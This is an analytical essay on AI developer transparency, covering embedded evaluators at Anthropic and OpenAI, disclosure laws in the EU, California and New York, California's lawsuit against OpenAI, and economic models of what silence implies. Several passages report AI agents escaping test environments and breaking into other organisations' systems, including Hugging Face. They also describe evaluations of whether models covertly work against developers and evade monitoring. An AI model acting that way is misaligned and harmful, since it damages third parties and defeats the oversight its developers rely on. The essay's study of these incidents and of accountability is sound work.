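Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture in mid-September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, and its staff will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training and speak to staff. But in October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

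Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work because, according to its explanation quoted by CNBC, the work is urgent and there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Under a pooled system, developers might all pay into a fund run by someone else, which would hire the evaluators, so an evaluator that criticised one developer would not lose its fee.

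Even with a pooled fund, Faculty would have a potential conflict of interest through its parent company, Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's products to large companies. If Faculty published a damning report on Claude, Accenture would find it harder to sell Claude. The evaluators' letter would rule out such an arrangement. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict.

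As a large consultancy, Accenture can supply more people than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and can more easily survive losing a client. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". He is right, and to earn that trust Faculty would need to publish its terms with Anthropic and say whether it is one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic may approve.

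Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits about pilots that the non-profits would pay for themselves. These pilots would avoid both of the financial problems with Accenture, but METR would still depend on continued access. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presents them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on the task, assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The main tasks, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are as follows:

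- Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice. It will see selected models and training checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), along with training data and monitoring records.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
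- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and help debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but thezvi points out that helping OpenAI's engineers fix their training is closer to contract work than to an independent check.

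Apollo Research has published the fullest terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how each redaction affects what they can judge. It can also say publicly what it was unable to examine, a right it considers essential to the pilot.

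Apollo's access is narrower. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee could therefore hardly use this route to report a problem without the company's knowledge.

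Apollo also faces limits on publishing what employees say. Suppose an engineer on the approved list says that her team ignored an alarm during training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. But if OpenAI also withholds the records, readers will learn that something is missing without learning what the engineer said.

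Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages matter because people often tell colleagues about problems that they never write up in a formal document. OpenAI could reasonably object to opening all of Slack, which also contains personal remarks and unrelated trade secrets, but it could let assessors search the channels on a particular training run.

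The scope is narrow too. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi complains that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In September, OpenAI had wanted assessors to do something very similar, by asking whether its teams followed the conditions of a safety case.

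Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to test those models, so those are the results they most need from an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

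That may be true, but it is not what Altman promised. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He has a personal dispute with the company, but evaluators with a reason to stay on good terms with it have made similar criticisms. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Transluce said its pilot did not offer employee-like access, and Apollo said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also called the pilot an ambitious first step.

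OpenAI has come closer to keeping its promise of editorial independence, at least with Apollo. Apollo may still be unable to answer its main question, but it can say so and explain why. Readers would then know that "we found no subversion" applied only to the material Apollo could see.

### How the arrangements compare

The table leaves out Goodfire because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. "Not established" means the public accounts above don't settle the matter.

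| Condition | Hugging Face investigation | Summer monitoring pilot | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI, from November | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chose the evaluator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scope | One incident | One monitoring system | Not established in detail | Four agreed claims | One training run | OpenAI's alignment tests |
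| Employee-like access | Partly; fuller transcripts came late | Partly; some staff, and only with an escort | Promised | No | No | No |
| Time | Six days on site | Three weeks | Not established | Four months | Not established | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 |
| Financial independence | Yes for METR | Yes for METR | No | Not established | Yes, apart from free access | Not established |
| Evaluator controls its published conclusions | Yes, after feedback from OpenAI | Partly; only a broad summary | Not established; Anthropic may approve new firms' reports | Yes, but OpenAI can limit the evidence | Not established in detail | Not for internal-only models |
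| Readers can learn of redactions | Yes | No | Not established | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI follows its stated practice | Yes, if OpenAI follows its stated practice |
| Protection from retaliation | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

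## What changes when the law requires disclosure?

Apollo could accept or decline the access OpenAI offered, but it had no right to demand more. A law can create that right, set a deadline, and punish a developer that misses it. But legislators also decide who receives the information, and under the new AI laws much of it goes to governments in confidence.

### Who must disclose what, and by when

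The European Union's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, since 2 August 2025. They must publish a summary of the data they trained each model on, adopt a copyright policy, and give technical information to companies that build products on the model. They must also keep fuller documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can ask to see. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The training-data summary is the only one of these documents that the Act requires developers to publish.

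The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties and is more specific than the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree, for example, to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. They have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still binds both.

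California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the act mainly requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, assess catastrophic risks, and publish transparency reports. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million.

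A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The White House commitments set no such deadline. If Google released a frontier model today and published its safety results weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could no longer argue that it had no deadline. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

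Other information goes only to the state. Developers confidentially submit reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This gives the state some information about unreleased models that outsiders can't examine. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the California Legislature barred it from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

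New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report any incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred.

| Law | What the public gets | What goes to the authorities | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
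| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A training-data summary | Documentation on request; serious incidents for the most powerful models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
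| New York's RAISE Act | Information on safety protocols | Incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois' SB 315 will require audits from 2028, which California's SB 53 does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, supports such checks. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach in which companies publish information to clear standards that policymakers set, and independent parties verify the safety claims. California has done more about publication than verification. A state official who receives a developer's own summary of its risks has much the same difficulty checking it as someone reading a system card. How much the Illinois audits help outsiders will depend on who chooses the auditor and how much of the audit becomes public, the two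 points on which the White House Accord is weakest.

Bommasani and colleagues also call for whistleblower protection, and SB 53 provides some. It protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the law would not clearly protect an engineer who reported a problem to METR.

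### How a company's own policy becomes binding

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and makes it a violation to break it. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model for cyber capabilities before release and then skips the test, the attorney general can sue. Before 2026, the developer would have faced only criticism.

xAI is an example of the older situation. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company violated the safety policy it had published in August 2025 when it released Grok Code Fast 1 soon afterwards. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the lapse had no consequence under it.

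The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore possibly SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said it was "confident in our compliance". Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, so a watchdog's accusation may never get a ruling.

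In September, the Midas Project, the watchdog that Tyler Johnston founded, made a more detailed allegation, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, a document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model would get a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

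OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier in any category. The cards do rate the models under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

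OpenAI may never have assigned the missing tiers, which would be hard to reconcile with its framework's commitment to assign them. Or it may have assigned them but not published them. The dispute would then be about what the transparency report has to contain, since SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but the attorney general can demand the records. OpenAI's answer is more persuasive for cyber offence than for loss of control. Its Critical rating for Astra gives readers more information about cyber offence than a tier would, but OpenAI doesn't point to an equivalent rating for loss of control.

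The February and September allegations also need to be assessed separately, because OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework three months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Whether the model's release broke the law depends on the policy in force in February.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

Johnston told Fortune that companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". That requirement gives companies a reason to choose rules so loose that they can't break them.

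Suppose a company releases ten models a year and promises to rate each in four categories, for a total of 40 ratings. If its staff have a 2% chance of missing any one rating, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A rival that promises only to "consider relevant risks" has almost no chance of a breach. The first company therefore faces more legal risk, even though it has told the public far more about what it will do.

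The text of SB 53 does little to prevent this. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks, which a company could do in a few general paragraphs. Large developers must address a list of subjects, including their thresholds, their use of outside evaluators, and how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. But a framework that covered one of these subjects loosely would be much safer from challenge than one that left it out.

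Companies have other reasons to be specific, such as reassuring large customers or following the EU Code. The fine is also too small to influence their wording much, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The prospect of a lawsuit in which the company's own words are the main evidence probably deters them more.

There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. In August 2025, before the bill became law, xAI softened its promise to notify law enforcement. OpenAI wrote its four categories and three tiers into a framework after the law took effect, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. OpenAI's next revision will be a better test. If OpenAI responds to the Midas Project by publishing the tiers, the law will have produced more disclosure. If OpenAI deletes them, it will have to publish the new text and a justification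 within 30 days, so outsiders will at least be able to see what it removed.

Legislators could weaken the incentive by requiring some specific content from every developer, such as a rating for each named risk at every release. The careful company in the example would then have less to lose, because its rival would have to make the same promise.

### Europe's training-data summaries

The training data summaries that the EU requires are an early test of whether a mandate gets developers to publish something they would rather keep secret. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed the few that existed by March 2026, grading five summaries with a framework built from research on quality management in software. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for its SmolLM model and Swiss AI's for Apertus, which got top marks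 throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

They found no summaries to assess from the leading developers, and name OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that had failed to publish one. Some developers had written a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the Commission's template requires.

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can produce an adequate summary, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about the workload, but developers also differ in what they risk by disclosing. Swiss AI and Hugging Face already build their models in the open, so a summary requires little from them beyond the time to write it. For OpenAI or Google, a list of sources could help copyright holders in court and rivals in the market. The mandate had so far produced summaries mainly from developers with little to hide, although other developers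 need a mandate more.

Delayed enforcement explains part of this result. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until 2 August 2026, so in March a developer that published nothing faced little legal risk. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were exploiting this delay.

A further transition period gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the 2025 cutoff, so in March 2026 it did not yet have to publish a summary for that model. A model first put on the market in September 2025 had no such grace period.

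Which group a model belongs to isn't always obvious. Under the Commission's guidelines, later versions built from the same initial large training run count as the same model. A company could therefore release a product under a new name in 2026 and argue that the model dates from before August 2025. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know when the training run took place and which products came from it, and developers often don't disclose this.

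The March review is therefore good evidence that a legal duty without penalties did not change the leading companies' behavior, but it can't show what they do now that the Commission can impose fines. A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. GPT-6 Astra, released a month after the Commission gained its powers, is a suitable test of whether the threat of fines makes a difference. Unless OpenAI can trace Astra to an older model, it must publish a summary for the EU public, and anyone can check whether it has.

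### An attack that did not have to be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under the state's SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds. Two are theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Any harm at Hugging Face was far below those thresholds.

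The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count. LawAI, which researches AI law, thinks the attack may meet some parts of this definition. The exception might not apply, because the cybersecurity evaluation OpenAI's agents were in was meant to measure hacking, not deception. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself, as opposed to breaking into someone else's servers.

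LawAI calls the $1 billion threshold "an exceptionally high bar" for such a light reporting duty. The criticism is fair, because reporting burdens a developer far less than a shutdown or redesign would, and governments can use a report to prevent harm only if they receive it beforehand. A lower threshold would bring in more trivial cases, but a state office receives the reports in confidence, so a false alarm would do the company little damage.

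The public would not have learned about the Hugging Face incident any sooner under a stricter rule. OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it, well within the 15-day limit, and a report to the state would have been confidential. A stricter rule would matter more for incidents that no victim or researcher notices, because the developer could otherwise stay silent.

In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

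### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its title page two laws that are much older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The claims from the complaint described below are allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* emphasized at the time of filing that no court had ruled on any of them.

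The deception claim bears most directly on disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while knowing that the models were dangerous and the environments flawed. It also alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards during training and testing, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

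To win on this point, the state would have to show that particular assurances were misleading given the facts. That would be hard with a general statement that OpenAI takes security seriously, and easier with a statement that it constantly monitors its tests, which could be compared with the company's records. So, as with SB 53, specific assurances carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company could not avoid the nuisance claim by saying nothing, though, because that claim concerns what it did and the danger to others.

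California also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent reaching a forbidden website to one breaking into a government database, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. But OpenAI had published reports on only some of its incidents, and the public learned the total because a state had asked for it.

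The two sides disagree about how well OpenAI answered. Bonta's office announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. In the complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. The state says the company supplied public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office said the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

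OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, disputed this account. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to, and he described its response to the attack as extensive and transparent (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The full statement, in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards, and the framework for disclosing misalignment. He also objected to the state singling out OpenAI.

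Those publications include details that embarrassed the company. But they don't settle the dispute over the subpoena, because a company chooses what goes into its own reports, while an investigator asks for what it left out. OpenAI might have good grounds to resist some requests, for example if they were too broad or covered privileged legal advice. The subpoena and OpenAI's replies would show whether it did.

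California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from any misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, and a trial could reveal internal records that no disclosure law requires OpenAI to publish.

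## What should an outsider infer from silence or from a claim that cannot be checked?

A court may take years to decide whether OpenAI misled the public about how it monitors its models. A hospital choosing an AI agent must decide much sooner whether to believe the developer's assurances, usually without seeing any internal records. It can still consider why a company made a claim, and why it published nothing on another subject.

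### Trust and trustworthiness

The signatories of the White House Accord say its controls and audits will give the public confidence. More confidence is an improvement only if the companies deserve it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is a response, from trustworthiness, which people have to judge before they respond. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, an account of her work's influence, the goal is to place and refuse trust intelligently, in specific matters and on evidence. Someone might trust Anthropic to report a benchmark score accurately and still doubt its judgement that a model falls below CB-2.

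Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting it. The definition applies whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. A hospital trusts an AI developer in this sense if it connects the developer's agent to patient records before reading any results from tests of the agent.

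One account of trust traces trustworthiness to ability, integrity and benevolence. An AI developer has ability if it is competent at finding and controlling its models' dangers. It has integrity if it keeps to principles that the outsider finds acceptable, including honesty. It has benevolence if it wants to do good to the people who depend on it for reasons other than profit.

A developer's competence, honesty and intentions can vary independently, so evidence about one may be little help in judging the others. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's slow discovery counts against its competence at monitoring and its quick announcement counts modestly in favour of its honesty, but we can infer little about its intentions from either.

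Intentions are the hardest of these to observe. O'Neill leaves them out of her list of qualities to judge in the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, which consists of honesty, competence and reliability. An outsider who can't tell what a company's executives want can still check whether it published its last ten reports on time. But reliability isn't enough by itself. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who predictably punishes whoever brings bad news, so nobody will risk telling him anything.

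They also point out that people can cooperate with someone they don't trust if an outside power would punish deceit. A developer that publishes a safety report on launch day because California requires it has shown that it obeys the law. Obeying the law may be all the public needs for that report, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do about an internal model that the law doesn't cover.

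The model is limited here because Mayer and colleagues built it for one individual trusting another. A company may have an honest safety team and executives who overrule it, and both may leave within a year. Clark (2024) asks "how, if at all" a business can be trustworthy, and describes people's dealings with businesses as mostly reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it relates to reliance. Outsiders can ask whether they can rely on a particular claim without settling that disagreement.

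### Why silence might reveal the worst

Economists have a strong argument that a company with good results will disclose them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but cannot lie about it. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

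The same reasoning works for safety results. Suppose developers' results are spread evenly from 0 (alarming) to 100 (excellent), and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer:

1. Customers treat a silent developer as average, so they assume a result of 50. Every developer above 50 gains by publishing.
2. Now only developers between 0 and 50 are silent, and their average is 25. Customers lower their estimate to 25, so everyone above 25 publishes.
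3. The average of the remaining silent developers is 12.5, so everyone above 12.5 publishes, and so on down.

In the end only a developer with a result of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman's buyers can work out the end point in advance, without watching it happen or having any experience of the seller.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

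Some of this argument's assumptions must fail for AI. If they all held, there would be little need for laws requiring disclosure, and outsiders could read every missing report as an alarming result. But SemiAnalysis found published safety results for fewer than 4% of Chinese releases, and Staufer and colleagues found none from the developers of most AI agents. It is hard to believe that nearly all of these products had the worst possible results.

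### Why developers with decent results may stay silent

Publishing a result may take staff time, help rivals or create the legal risk that comes with making a specific statement. Suppose these drawbacks equal a loss of 10 on the same scale, so a developer with a result of 20 is left with 10 if it publishes. If everyone below 20 stays silent, customers correctly assume that a silent developer has a result of 10, the average of that group. The developer at 20 therefore does equally well either way, and only developers above 20 publish.

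Silence is still bad news, but outsiders should now infer a result of about 10 instead of 0. When results are evenly spread, the cut-off for publishing is twice the cost, so a cost of 25 would keep half the developers silent. But outsiders rarely know the cost, and it can differ between subjects. For example, publishing the result of a politeness test costs a company much less than publishing details of its security.

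Readers may also doubt whether the information exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers this doubt among investors as one explanation for why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce the firm's future earnings.

Suppose one developer in four has not run a particular test, outsiders cannot tell which, and publishing is again free. Developers with results above about 33 publish, and those with lower results stay silent. Half of the silent developers are then untested and would average 50 if tested, while the other half are hiding results that average about 17. The average for the whole silent group is about 33, so the unravelling stops there, because a developer with a result of 30 would look worse if it published than if it stayed silent.

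*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds a similar pattern in a model of company managers and investors. The manager discloses news only if it is favourable enough, both when disclosure is costly and when investors doubt that the manager is informed.

Dye's theory fits AI only partly, because a developer that has no test results to disclose, on biological weapons for example, may have broken a promise to run the tests. It could remove doubt about whether it ran them by publishing a list of its tests, even if it had to withhold the results. Outsiders would then know when the developer was withholding a result, and could be more suspicious in those cases.

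Another assumption is that readers are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They tended to withhold more when they expected receivers' reactions to make it worthwhile, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

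If readers take silence to mean a result of 40 on the scale used above, every developer below 40 stays silent. Those developers' results average 20, so readers overrate them by 20 points on average. Feedback on the hidden results would correct this error, but people outside an AI company seldom get it. A hospital buying software is in a very different situation from the receivers in a laboratory game. Professional buyers may be more suspicious than those receivers, but they may also get even less feedback.

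Some of the best performers stay silent too. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants, from A to D. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory predicts. But among A restaurants, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think part of the best explanation is "countersignalling", in which a restaurant with a strong reputation shows by staying silent that it doesn't need the grade.

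An AI developer might behave the same way, but its customers can't tell whether a model would help with a weapon as easily as diners can taste their food. The restaurant evidence is a reason not to treat every silence as an admission, but it doesn't justify giving famous companies the benefit of the doubt.

### Publishing only the best results

Most large developers publish something, so it is often harder to tell what they left out. A system card can be accurate throughout and still omit the worst test result. Milgrom acknowledges that his full-disclosure result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can confirm a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

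Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a system card could do the same. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, with scores spread evenly and independently from 0 to 100, and publishes the best five. On average, those five will have a mean of about 86, and the lowest will be about 76. A reader who took them as typical would put the model's overall mean at 86, when the expected mean is 50. Under Milgrom's rule, the reader would assume that the other 15 scored no higher than 76. Spreading them evenly from 0 to 76 gives an overall mean of about 50, which is correct.

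This correction works only if the reader knows that there were 20 tests. Milgrom suggests treating the number of tests as something the buyer can't verify, but he doesn't work out that version. With AI, outsiders usually can't verify such a number. For example, OpenAI's six September incident reports didn't come with a total number of incidents.

### How much silence should change an estimate

Outsiders can judge what a company's silence means by asking how often it would stay silent after a good result and how often after a bad one. Suppose 20 of every 100 developers got a bad result on some test, and developers disclose 90% of good results and 10% of bad ones. Then 18 developers with bad results and eight with good results would stay silent. Silence would therefore raise the chance of a bad result from 20% to 69% (18 of 26), leaving a 31% chance that the result was good.

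If only half of the 80 developers with good results disclose them, the other 40 are silent too. Then 18 of the 58 silent developers have bad results, so silence raises the chance of a bad result only to 31%.

| Good results disclosed | Bad results disclosed | Chance that a silent developer has a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 20%, as before |
| 4% | 1% | About 20% |

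The last row is close to the overall disclosure rate that SemiAnalysis found among Chinese developers. When almost nobody publishes, an outsider can infer almost nothing about a model from one more missing report. The low rate is grounds for criticizing the industry's habits, but not much reason to single out one release. But if a company has published its score on the same hacking test for its last five models and omits it for the sixth, the omission deserves much more attention.

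A known reason for silence should also affect the estimate. A company whose policy is to publish nothing about minor updates will be silent whether the results are good or bad. OpenAI could offer this kind of explanation for GPT-4.1. Outsiders should check whether the company stated the policy before it had the results, because a company could excuse any omission with an explanation it thought of afterwards.

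The same method shows why an assurance without evidence is so uninformative. If a company would say "our model is safe" equally often after a good result and a bad one, readers learn nothing from the statement, even if it is true, and should still put the chance of a bad result at 20%. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to find because outsiders seldom learn about the bad results that companies hide. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 5% of developers had bad results, the silence that implied a 69% chance of bad results would imply a 32% chance. The example also leaves out developers that ran no test and covers only one instance of silence. Two missing reports from the same company may have a single cause, such as an understaffed publications team, so counting them as independent evidence would exaggerate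 the risk.

### When lying doesn't pay

The unravelling argument assumes that companies can keep quiet but cannot lie. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, it depends on antifraud laws strong enough to stop sellers from lying. Without those laws, a developer with a result of 10 could announce 90.

Grossman argues that if a claim is free to verify later, an honest seller will guarantee it, so buyers should treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Some claims are too vague to guarantee. His example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" is undefined. A developer's claim to have "industry-leading safeguards" has the same problem. A claim like "The model refused 297 of these 300 requests" is more useful because it could be shown to be false.

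A penalty deters a false claim only if someone is likely enough to discover that the claim is false. Suppose a company gains 10 from a false claim, keeps that gain even if exposed, and loses 40 if exposed. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the company gains 10 − 40*p* on average by lying. That is negative, and the penalty deters the lie, only when *p* is above 25%. If the company also lost its original gain when exposed, the threshold would fall to 20%.

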